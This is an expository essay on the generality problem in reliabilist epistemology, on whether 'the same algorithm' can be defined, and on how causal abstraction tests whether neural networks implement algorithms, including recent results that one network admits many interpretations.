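William Alston proposed in 1995 that each process carries out a function from inputs to beliefs, and that this function determines the process's type. Smith's inputs are the features of the scene that she responds to, such as leaf shape. Conee and Feldman reply that she is carrying out many functions at once. One maps this exact leaf shape to the belief that there is a maple, another maps a range of similar shapes to the same belief, and another maps many leaf shapes to beliefs about many species. Similarly, a pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling.

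Using the narrowest function would give a unique answer, but it would make some guesses perfectly reliable. If someone guesses that 1,009 is prime, the narrowest function produces only that belief, which is always true.

Mark McEvoy proposed a somewhat broader rule for beliefs that don't rest on other beliefs. He takes the inputs to be information about things in the outside world. Two episodes then belong to the same type if the scenes are perceptually equivalent and the resulting beliefs are the same kind. Smith would use the same type of process on two maples that looked alike to her, so the type could have more than one instance.

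It is hard to see how McEvoy's rule, which uses only inputs and outputs, could deal with a case that Conee and Feldman had used against Alston, although McEvoy argued that his rule avoids the objections to similar proposals. Smith and Jones look at the same elm leaf, whose edge has a number of notches that only elms have. Smith recognises the leaf. Jones believes for no good reason that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Both start from the same sight and reach the same true belief by different steps, yet only Smith's belief is justified. A rule that ignores the steps can't use them to tell the two beliefs apart.

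### Beebe's statistical rule

James Beebe's 2004 solution takes the steps into account again. Drawing on Marr's levels of explanation, Beebe required all episodes of a type to solve the same kind of information-processing problem, use the same algorithm, and take place in systems with the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same basic capacities, though the systems' physical parts can differ.

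These conditions still leave many types. If every episode of a type uses the same algorithm, so does every episode that happens on a Wednesday. Beebe therefore added a statistical test. A feature F matters to a type T if

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

Whether a belief is justified depends on the broadest type that meets the three conditions and can't be divided by any feature that matters.

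We can apply this rule to the X-ray network, which uses one algorithm for every image. The type of machine matters, because the success rate is 90% overall but 70% for portable machines. For portable X-rays, the patient's age matters too, because the rate is 50% for children and 75% for adults. If nothing else changes the rate, the right type for the girl's result is portable X-rays of children, which correctly leaves out the day of the week.

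Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that Beebe's rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same as truth. Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, explains the second possibility. Whether the network reads an X-ray correctly is itself a feature of that X-ray. This feature divides the portable X-rays of children into 20 with a success rate of 100% and 20 with a rate of 0%. The broadest type that can't be divided further is therefore either all the correct results or all the incorrect ones. If the network happened to be right about the girl, its process would count as perfectly reliable.

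Banning words such as "correct" from descriptions of types would not be enough, because a list of the exact images the network gets wrong would divide the cases in the same way. Dutant and Olsson also consider revising the statistical rule or allowing only natural kinds, but find serious problems with each change. Kampa agrees that Beebe's rule fails and offers a revised one, which has itself been criticised.

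### Algorithm and parameters

Lyons objects that whether a belief is true doesn't affect how someone arrives at it, so it shouldn't help define the process. In his own solution, published in 2019, two episodes belong to the same type if and only if they use exactly the same algorithm and have the same values for a set of variables he calls parameters.

Lyons uses multiplication to illustrate different algorithms. To work out 37 × 24, one system could look up the answer in a large table. Another could start at zero and add 37 twenty-four times. A third could use the method taught at school, which is to work out 4 × 37 = 148 and 20 × 37 = 740, then add them to get 888. To describe an algorithm completely, Lyons breaks each step into smaller steps until he reaches those that the hardware performs directly.

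A parameter is a psychological variable that affects processing systematically, according to a psychological law. Lyons's examples include attention, mood and the contrast of the image on the retina. Which variables are parameters depends on the algorithm. Repeated addition takes longer for 37 × 98 than for 37 × 24, because it needs 98 additions instead of 24. With the school method, what matters is the number of digits, which is the same in both problems.

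Lyons needs parameters because the same algorithm can be more reliable in some conditions than in others. Someone may use one algorithm to recognise trees in good and bad light, but the algorithm may often get dim images wrong. Drunkenness might add random errors to each step. A parameter can also affect which algorithm someone uses, as when a person with too much to think about falls back on a quick rule.

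We could divide types too finely here as well, by counting any algorithm for recognising animals as one algorithm for dogs and another for cats. Lyons prevents this by requiring the mechanism to be unitary, so that no part of it could do part of the job without help from other mechanisms. If damaging a person's ability to recognise dogs would necessarily damage her ability to recognise cats, she uses one algorithm for both. The requirement that parameters follow psychological laws rules out Wednesdays as a parameter, since no such law involves them.

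In Smith's case, the process is roughly the visual recognition of natural objects, with particular values for parameters such as image contrast, the size of the tree on her retina and the sharpness of her eyesight. The window isn't a parameter, because if the glass were frosted, it would affect the contrast of the image.

Lyons's theory gives a good result for someone who "multiplies" by adding. She gets 2 × 2 right, but her method works for only two of the 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9 (the other is 0 × 0). On this theory, her belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is therefore as unjustified as her belief that 3 × 3 is 6.

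Suppose someone judges an argument by trying for a fraction of a second to imagine a case where the premises are true and the conclusion false, and accepts the argument if she can't. She might accept both a valid argument ("if it rained, the grass is wet; it rained; so the grass is wet") and an invalid one ("if it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it rained"). She used the same process both times, so Lyons reaches the more surprising verdict that her two conclusions are equally justified. He accepts this because reliabilists already allow that a reliable process sometimes leads to a false belief.

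Lyons considers a birdwatcher who uses one algorithm for every species but identifies some much more accurately than others. If no parameter of the algorithm explains the difference, he counts all her identifications as equally justified, though some reliabilists disagree. Lyons may be right about justification, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on a network's reading of a patient's X-ray needs to know the network's success rate for similar X-rays, even if it processes every X-ray in the same way.

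Lyons also has to explain how his types can have success rates. Parameters such as contrast vary continuously, so an exact combination of values might occur only once. He suggests grouping the values into ranges, or defining reliability by what the process would do in other cases instead of what it has done. Both replies avoid the problem that made Beebe's rule fail, but with the first, the choice of ranges could affect the success rate.

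A larger difficulty for the reliability criterion is that reliability is not used to decide which episodes share a process. Lyons sorts episodes by algorithm and parameters, and only then asks how reliable each type is. He leaves psychologists to discover the algorithms and the laws. For an artificial network, someone would have to discover which internal differences count as differences of algorithm and which external conditions systematically affect the network.

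### How specific a process has to be

Lee (2007), in *The Representation of Judgment Heuristics and the Generality Problem*, argues that Gigerenzer's complaint about vague heuristics can help philosophers narrow down the types of process. Gigerenzer wanted psychologists to specify the form in which a heuristic takes in information. Lee compares a heuristic to a pocket calculator, which multiplies decimal numerals reliably but not binary ones. If someone types 11 × 11, meaning three times three in binary, the calculator shows 121 instead of 1001.

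Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage applied this idea to medical judgements in 1995. Imagine a doctor who has seen 1,000 people, of whom 10 had a disease. Eight of those 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. If a new patient has the symptom, the chance that he has the disease is

8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%.

Someone given the same facts as percentages can get this answer from Bayes's rule, but the calculation is longer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people answered correctly 16% of the time when a problem used percentages and 50% when it used counts. "Judging the probability of a disease" is too broad a type because it combines two tasks with different success rates.

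Lee concludes that a process should count in evaluating a belief only if it is specific enough to explain how the person reached that belief. This standard excludes representativeness, which doesn't explain why people find counts easier than percentages. Lee points out that Gigerenzer's own recognition heuristic, choosing the option one recognises, also falls short of the standard because Gigerenzer doesn't specify when people use it. Several processes may still meet the standard for the same belief.

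Beebe, Lyons and Lee think we need to know something about the steps before we can say which success rate matters. In *A Dynamical Perspective on the Generality Problem*, Stephens, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2021) look further inside, at patterns of neural activation that depend on a creature's cognitive architecture and past experience. Olsson, a co-author, had appealed to everyday categories ten years earlier.

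### Trusting AI without understanding it

According to computational reliabilism, someone can be justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, even when nobody can follow its steps. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed this view for computer simulations in "Grounds for Trust" (2018), and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability. Developers can check that a program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world. They can also test whether its results hold when its assumptions change. Users can look at its past successes and failures, and experts can judge whether it suits the task. A doctor could therefore trust the X-ray network without knowing what its internal values stand for, much as she trusts her own eyes without knowing how her brain processes images.

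The generality problem also applies to this view, which is attractive for systems as complicated as modern networks. The doctors' record of 1,000 results supports the network's next result only if that result is of the same type as the earlier ones. Suppose the developer updates the network, and the new version is also right 90% of the time. If the two versions' errors are independent, then out of every 1,000 X-rays the new version will misread 90 that the old version read correctly. The record applies to the new version if the type is "results from this product", but not if it is "results from this exact set of internal values".

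Beebe and Lyons would both ask whether the update changed the algorithm. A user who relies on computational reliabilism does so because she can't see how the network works, so she can't answer that question. She could sensibly ask for new tests after every update, but she would give up much of the evidence from past use and would still have to choose which kinds of patient to test.

New data cause a related difficulty even if the network stays the same. Lyons treats this as a separate problem because it concerns the environment in which we measure reliability, not the type of process. Durán and Formanek's sources of evidence can help. If a hospital knows how accurate the network is for each kind of X-ray and how common each kind will be, it can predict the new success rate without examining the network's internal mechanism, as in the calculation that gave 82.5%.

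That calculation doesn't work for a kind of X-ray that nobody has tested, such as those from a newly bought machine. The hospital has to judge whether the new images are similar to the old ones in the ways that affect the network. Suppose the network has learned to detect pneumonia partly from a label that the old machines printed on X-rays from the intensive care ward. If the new machine prints no label, the success rate could fall sharply, even though the images look the same to a doctor. An expert who knew that the network used the label could warn the hospital, but she would be relying on knowledge of the mechanism.

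## Whether "the same algorithm" can be defined

Beebe and Lyons classify processes partly by algorithm, and Pylyshyn requires two systems to use the same algorithm for strong equivalence. All three therefore need a way to tell when two programs express the same algorithm.

The natural proposal is to define an algorithm as a class of programs. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, imagines a professor who teaches an algorithm and asks the students to program it. If they work independently, they hand in many different programs for the same algorithm. Yanofsky defines the algorithm as the set of all programs that are "essentially" the same as theirs.

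Mathematicians often define things this way. The fractions 3/5 and 6/10 are different pairs of whole numbers, but they represent the same rational number because 3 × 10 = 5 × 6. Mathematicians can therefore define a rational number as a class of pairs, where (m, n) and (m′, n′) belong to the same class if mn′ = nm′.

Sorting programs into classes like this requires an equivalence relation, which must meet three conditions. Every program must be the same as itself (reflexivity). If A is the same as B, B must be the same as A (symmetry). If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, A must be the same as C (transitivity). Without transitivity, the classes could overlap.

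These conditions are easy to meet. One relation that meets them counts every program as a different algorithm, which would mean that every student handed in a new one. Another counts all programs that compute the same function as the same algorithm, which would mean that the scoring bank and the checklist bank share one. The logician Richard Shore asked for a relation between these extremes that matches what people mean by "the same algorithm", and called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2009) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such relation exists.

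### Euclid's algorithm in different steps

One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal. Modern textbooks usually divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder, stopping when the remainder is 0. A variant instead keeps the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. For 46 and 16, the remainder is 14, but the variant keeps 2 because the nearest multiple of 16 is 48.

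| Version | Pairs of numbers, starting from 46 and 16 | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | (46, 16), (30, 16), (14, 16), (14, 2), (12, 2), (10, 2), (8, 2), (6, 2), (4, 2), (2, 2) | 9 subtractions |
| Remainder | (46, 16), (16, 14), (14, 2), then remainder 0 | 3 divisions |
| Nearest multiple | (46, 16), (16, 2), then distance 0 | 2 divisions |

All three versions give the answer 2, and mathematicians call them all Euclid's algorithm, but there are good reasons to distinguish them. A child who can subtract but not divide can use only the subtraction version. For 1,000,000 and 1, that version takes 999,999 subtractions, while the remainder version takes one division.

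Whether the subtraction and remainder versions are the same depends on which operations count as single steps. Suppose a machine can only compare and subtract. To find the remainder of 46 divided by 16, it has to subtract 16 twice, going from 46 to 30 to 14. It then subtracts 14 from 16 once, and 2 from 14 seven times. These ten subtractions are the nine in Euclid's own version, in the same order, plus one more to reach 0. On this machine, the two versions differ only in when they stop.

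If the machine can find a remainder in one operation, the remainder version goes straight from (46, 16) to (16, 14) and never produces the number 30. We then can't pair each state of one version with a state of the other, which Buller's definition of strong equivalence requires.

Blass and colleagues therefore refuse to compare algorithms in a low-level programming language, where the two versions could turn into a single program. Anyone who considered them different algorithms would have to say that this program expressed both, so even reflexivity, the principle that a program expresses the same algorithm as itself, would be in doubt. Blass and colleagues instead use abstract state machines, a notation in which a programmer can treat either subtraction or division as one step.

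### Chains of small changes

Even someone who has settled the Euclid case may have trouble with transitivity. Suppose a bank asks each applicant six yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 questions it might ask. Another bank asks every applicant all 63 questions and looks up the answers in a table with 2⁶³ rows. The two banks always make the same decisions, but they seem to use different algorithms.

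We can imagine a series of banks between them. Bank k asks everyone the first k questions, starting from the top of the tree, and uses a table with 2ᵏ rows to look up where the answers lead. It then asks the remaining questions one at a time. Bank 1 is the original bank, and bank 63 uses the full table.

| k | Questions each applicant answers | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
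| 7 | 10 | 128 |
| 15 | 17 | 32,768 |
| 31 | 32 | about 2.1 billion |
| 63 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Blass and colleagues describe this chain for an abstract decision tree and regard the change from k to k + 1 as minor bookkeeping. It adds at most one question for any applicant, but it also doubles the table, which is a substantial increase when k is 62.

Their quicksort example avoids this objection. Quicksort picks an item from a list, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and does the same to each part. Programmers often stop dividing once a part has M or fewer items, and finish with insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time. For a list of 1,000 items, the program is ordinary quicksort when M is 1 and pure insertion sort when M is 1,000. Raising M by one, say from 10 to 11, never seems to create a new algorithm. But if the programs for neighbouring values of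 M are always the same algorithm, then by transitivity quicksort and insertion sort are the same algorithm too.

This is a version of the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. One could solve it by stipulating a cutoff, as the law does in setting adulthood at 18. A rule that quicksort ends at M = 500 would give an equivalence relation, but it wouldn't capture what people already mean by "the same algorithm", which is what Shore asked for.

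People also use different standards for "the same algorithm" depending on their purpose. Suppose one program turns a document into a coded message of 1,000 characters, and another reads the message. We could store the whole message and then read it, or we could save memory by rerunning the coding program each time the reader needs a character and keeping only that character. If each run takes 1,000 steps, the first method requires about 1,000 steps of coding and the second can require about a million. Someone programming a device with very little memory would call these different algorithms, while someone with a large computer and plenty of time might call the difference a detail of implementation.

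### Definitions for limited purposes

Yanofsky avoids some of these problems by working with a small programming language. Its programs combine a few simple functions, such as adding one, by running them in sequence, side by side, or in a loop whose number of repetitions is fixed before it starts. The language can't express every computable function.

He then lists changes that leave an algorithm the same. For example, a program can do two unrelated tasks in either order, or do the last repetition of a loop after the loop instead. These rules define an equivalence relation, so anyone who accepts them must also accept that two programs linked by a long chain of such changes implement the same algorithm. Applying the loop rule repeatedly turns a loop with 1,000 repetitions into 1,000 written-out copies of the same instruction.

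Yanofsky doesn't claim that his list is complete, and says that judging whether two programs are essentially the same is subjective. His follow-up, *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), describes the earlier list as one tentative answer. His work shows that we can define sameness precisely once we have chosen the rules, but it doesn't settle which ones to choose.

The computer scientist Robin Milner proposed that two programs express the same algorithm if each can simulate the other, carrying out the same "important" operations in the same order on the same data. In *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, the philosopher Walter Dean (2016) objects that we can't tell which operations are important unless we already know which algorithm the programs share.

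Dean also argues that Milner's conditions can conflict. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. To sort 4, 3, 2, 1, one program might merge 4 with 3 and then 2 with 1, while another merges the right-hand pair first. Both programs are standard ways of carrying out mergesort, but we can't match their steps by both order and the data they work on.

Yiannis Moschovakis (1998), in *On founding the theory of algorithms*, deals with this case by defining algorithms through equations instead of sequences of steps. For mergesort, the main equation is

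sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)),

unless u has at most one item, in which case sort(u) = u. From this and a similar equation for merging, he proves that sorting 2ⁿ items takes at most n × 2ⁿ comparisons, or 24 for a list of eight. The proof never mentions which half comes first, so both programs can be implementations of the one algorithm. He represents an algorithm by the mathematical structure that its equations describe, and counts two algorithms as the same if their structures match part for part.

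Moschovakis concedes in *Elementary recursive algorithms* (2021) that representing algorithms as equations has a weakness, because the equations don't specify how to solve them. He therefore needs a separate theory of which programs implement an algorithm. He also holds that algorithms make sense only relative to some given data and operations. For example, equations that use division start from different operations than equations that use only subtraction.

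Yuri Gurevich, one of Blass's co-authors, had taken a different approach with abstract state machines. Each machine has a set of possible states, a set of starting states, and a rule that gives the next state. Two machines are equivalent if all three match. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) extends this definition to algorithms that exchange information with their surroundings during a step.

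This relation depends heavily on what the states record. If banks 1 and 63 each decide in a single step, they are equivalent when their states record only the decision, but not when the states also record which questions each bank asked. The relation is also stricter than most people would like, because renaming a variable produces a different machine. Blass and colleagues add that names can matter in practice, since a program with variable names as long as *War and Peace* could crash the software that reads it.

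Gurevich claims that an abstract state machine can represent any algorithm of the kinds he studies at its natural level of detail. Blass and Gurevich (2002) reaffirmed this claim and reported progress in extending it to parallel algorithms. The claim is compatible with their later argument against a general equivalence relation, because every algorithm could have a machine that represents it even if no rule determined when two machines represented the same algorithm.

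### Matching step by step and still differing

In *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, Gurevich and Huggins give an example of two programs that match very closely but still differ in ways that could matter. They were replying to Leslie Lamport's *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder*. Both papers discuss a ring buffer, which stores incoming items in N slots until it can send them on. If the buffer has four slots, numbered 0 to 3, items 0 to 3 fill them in order, and item 4 goes into slot 0 once item 0 has left.

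Lamport proved that two programs are equivalent even though they divide the work among processes differently. The first has one process that receives every item and another that sends every item. The second has N processes, each of which receives and sends the items for a single slot. Lamport said that the difference between two processes and four was no more fundamental than the difference between 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

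Gurevich and Huggins proved by another method that every run of either program corresponds, move for move, to a run of the other, once we translate between their ways of counting items. But the two-process program counts items with whole numbers that keep growing, so it could eventually run out of memory, while the N-process program uses only single bits. The two-process program also shares N + 2 memory locations between processes, while the N-process program shares 2N. With 100 slots, that is 102 locations against 200, so the N-process program would cost more for a user who had to pay for shared memory.

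Gurevich and Huggins list several reasonable standards for calling two programs equivalent. One requires only that the programs give the same outputs. Others also require that they take a similar amount of time, that they take exactly the same time, or that no observer can tell them apart. The ring buffers take exactly the same time, but an observer who could see the memory would tell them apart. Gurevich and Huggins conclude that no single standard is best for all purposes.

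### No fact, degrees or levels

Dean gives the best argument that there is no fact about which programs share an algorithm. He compares algorithms to numbers. Set theorists can represent the number 2 by a set with two members or by a set with one, and arithmetic works equally well either way, so there is no reason to say that one of these sets, rather than the other, is the number 2. Similarly, a machine that runs Euclid's algorithm has an exact number of states and an exact running time, but computer scientists don't usually attribute these to the algorithm itself. Their practice doesn't determine which mathematical object the algorithm is, or which equivalence relation between programs is correct. William MacAskill has used a related claim against functional decision theory.

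This argument counts against one correct relation for every purpose, but it doesn't show that every comparison is arbitrary. By Moschovakis's theorem, mergesort never needs more than 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 items, while ordinary insertion sort can need 499,500. A relation that treated them as the same algorithm would be useless for studying sorting efficiency. We can also tell that M = 1 and M = 1,000 fall on different sides of the boundary of quicksort without knowing exactly where that boundary is.

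The chains suggest that sameness comes in degrees. Bank 2 is more like bank 1 than bank 63 is, and we can say so without picking a point where the algorithm changes. Degrees of sameness would also help explain why transitivity failed for the lenders compared within a tolerance. A mathematician's blog post, God Plays Dice's *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), suggested that the space of programs might be "effectively continuous".

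But we would need a way to measure the distance between two programs, and Blass and colleagues point out that there is no natural one. Bank 31 is almost halfway between banks 1 and 63 by number of questions, but less than a billionth of the way by number of rows in the table. So if we treat sameness as a matter of degree, we still face the same kind of choice as before, because we have to decide which differences to measure.

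The view that sameness is relative to a level of description explains more of the examples. On this view, competent people disagree about Euclid's algorithm because some treat division as one step and others as many, and they can settle the disagreement by stating which operations they count as basic and what they include in a state. Moschovakis and Gurevich disagree about what algorithms are, but both need the basic operations before they can define one. The chains are also less of a problem, because specifying M as part of the algorithm gives 1,000 different algorithms, while treating it as an adjustable setting gives one.

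Once we choose a level, whether two systems run the same algorithm is a matter of fact. For example, if we treat finding a remainder as one operation and record the pair of numbers after each step, the subtraction version passes through (30, 16) and the remainder version doesn't. But a claim that two systems run the same algorithm is incomplete until it specifies the level, and people who choose different levels can disagree and both be right.

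A programming language supplies a list of basic operations for a written program, but a brain or a trained neural network comes with no such list. A researcher who claims that a network finds remainders by division rather than repeated subtraction therefore has to show that something inside it works as a single division step.

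## When a neural network implements an algorithm

To show that a network finds remainders by division, a researcher has to say which of its internal states stand for which states of the algorithm. An early proposal was that a physical system implements an algorithm if the system's states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that every step of the algorithm matches a change in the system. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything meets this condition.

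Putnam's argument is about finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B while a rock warms in the sun.

| Minute | Machine | Rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20.0°C |
| 2 | B | 20.1°C |
| 3 | A | 20.2°C |
| 4 | B | 20.3°C |

If "A" stands for "20.0 or 20.2 degrees" and "B" for "20.1 or 20.3 degrees", the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine. Since the rock is never in the same state twice, we could match it to any other sequence in the same way. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992, using a wall and a word-processing program. If this kind of mapping counts as implementing an algorithm, every system implements every algorithm, and we learn nothing from finding that two systems share one.

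Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* with a stricter account of implementation, which requires the mapping to also be right about what would have happened with other inputs and in other states. The checklist bank's program would have refused the applicant if her record had been bad, but nothing in the list of temperatures corresponds to a different applicant. The account also requires the parts of the system to match the parts of the algorithm. If a program stores an applicant's record and income separately, separate parts of the machine must hold them and affect each other as the program specifies. Chalmers concluded that very few systems can implement a given automaton.

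Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited period, any ordinary physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and it might matter to someone who thinks that consciousness depends only on what actually happens in a brain. But a decision procedure also covers cases that never arise, so two systems can match on one run without sharing a procedure. Shagrir raises a more relevant worry, arguing that even theories like Chalmers's allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once.

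### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a modern version of Chalmers's reply, and researchers can test it on neural networks because they can change any value inside one. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, where each variable is calculated from earlier ones by a rule. To intervene on a variable, we ignore its rule and set its value ourselves.

Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

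τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. We get the left side by changing the network, running it and translating the result. We get the right side by making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

The alignment map specifies which internal states of the network stand for which values of the algorithm's variables. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own group of neurons and leaves out any remaining neurons. More flexible kinds express a layer's activations (the values of its neurons) in new coordinates and match variables to those coordinates instead of to neurons.

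The most common test is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines formally. An experimenter runs the system on a "base" input but replaces one internal value with the value it would have had on a "source" input. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the final outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. When the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing, so those cases measure only whether the system and the algorithm normally give the same output.

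### Two ways to compute XOR

Swaps can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. For example, XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two values, x and y, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes it as "(x or y) and not (x and y)", and another as "(x and not y) or (not x and y)".

| x, y | x or y | x and y | First method's output | x and not y | not x and y | Second method's output |
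|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we run both methods on (0, 0), but replace the first intermediate value with the one computed on (1, 1). In the first method, "x or y" becomes 1 while "x and y" stays 0, so the output is 1. In the second method, "x and not y" is 0 for both inputs, so the output stays 0.

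Four base inputs and four source inputs make 16 possible swaps of the first intermediate value. The two methods give the same output for ten of them. A network that ran the second method would therefore score 62.5% if an experimenter treated its value for "x and not y" as the value of "x or y". So a score well above zero is not much evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm.

### Finding an alignment in a trained network

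Atticus Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search to find which parts of a trained network represent an algorithm's variables. An experimenter proposes an algorithm and chooses how many coordinates represent each variable. A computer then adjusts a rotation of a layer's activations so that swapping those coordinates between inputs changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The experimenter measures how often the output matches the prediction on swaps not used in the search.

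Researchers have often tested this on a task based on the psychologist David Premack's work with animals. The network receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if both pairs match or both differ, and "false" otherwise. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues first built a network by hand to run this algorithm. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, which makes 81² = 6,561 swaps for each intermediate result and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

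In a network that had learned the task from examples, Geiger's group couldn't find separate sets of neurons for the two intermediate values. They found the values only after rotating the layer's coordinates. Training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron carries part of several pieces. A method that could match variables only to whole neurons would therefore miss many of them. But the more freedom researchers have in choosing a map, the more reason they have to worry about Putnam's rock.

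### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standard tests pick out a single explanation of a network. They trained a network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might produce the behaviour by itself.

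They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then counted how many ways each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", while remaining consistent with the neurons' activations. The average was 535.8 per circuit, and the total was 45,543.

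They then took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate values. After leaving out redundant alignments, they found 159 with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Swaps can separate two algorithms once we have fixed which neurons stand for which values, but may not if we can choose different neurons for each algorithm.

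These counts overstate the disagreement. A circuit that works with or without one weak connection, for example, counts as two. Many of the explanations also propose the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it. XOR has so few inputs that it is unusually easy for an explanation to pass every test. But some of the explanations do propose different algorithms, so Shagrir's worry about one system with several automata applies to a real network.

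Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but didn't bring it down to one. This gives some hope that networks that have to do many things with limited space will have fewer explanations.

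Méloux and colleagues couldn't list every circuit in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they listed all 3,209 in its last few layers. They accept that language models might not have this problem, but say that anyone who thinks so should show why.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. Under five assumptions, if an alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The result covers swaps of values that the network and algorithm can reach from some input, including swaps that use the results of earlier swaps.

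| Assumption | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|
| We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer | Almost certainly true of an untrained transformer, if we ignore rounding |
| In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice |
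| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for a large network and a simple algorithm |
| The network gives the right answers | True of most networks that anyone would want to explain |

For example, suppose a network computes XOR by the second method, and its hidden layer has three neurons. The first two hold "x and not y" and "not x and y". The third holds 0.1 if x is 1 and 0 if it isn't. The network outputs 1 if the first two neurons add up to more than 0.5, so the third neuron has no effect on the output.

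We can make this network appear to use the first method. We describe each hidden state by two new quantities, the value of "x or y" and a label for the input. Ordinary runs produce only four combinations of these quantities. Swapping the value of "x or y" while keeping the label can produce four more. The network never reaches those four by itself, so we can choose which hidden states they stand for.

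| x or y | Label | When it occurs | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | ordinary run | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | ordinary run | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | ordinary run | (1, 0, 0.1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | ordinary run | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | only after a swap | (5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | only after a swap | (0, 0, 7) | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | only after a swap | (0, 0, 8) | 0 |
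| 0 | 1, 1 | only after a swap | (0, 0, 9) | 0 |

The earlier swap, with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changes "x or y" from 0 to 1 and keeps the label "0, 0". Following the table, we put the network into the state (5, 0, 0), and it outputs 1, as the first method does. All 16 swaps now agree with the first method, although the network hasn't changed. We chose hidden states that would give the answers we wanted, much as the programmers of Block's machine chose its replies.

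The third neuron matters even though it doesn't affect the output. Without it, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) would produce the same hidden state, and no map could give that state two different values for "x or y". This is why Sutter and colleagues must assume that different inputs always produce different activations.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different kinds, including rotations and more flexible maps built from reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, the flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, while rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Someone who tried only rotations might conclude that the intermediate values were no longer there in the third layer. The flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained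 networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Of the models they trained maps on, only the larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned this task. Yet with flexible maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy.

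These random models couldn't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The maps must have supplied the ability the models lacked. A flexible map is itself a network trained on the algorithm's answers, and it can learn to turn almost any activations that preserve the input into activations that lead to the right name.

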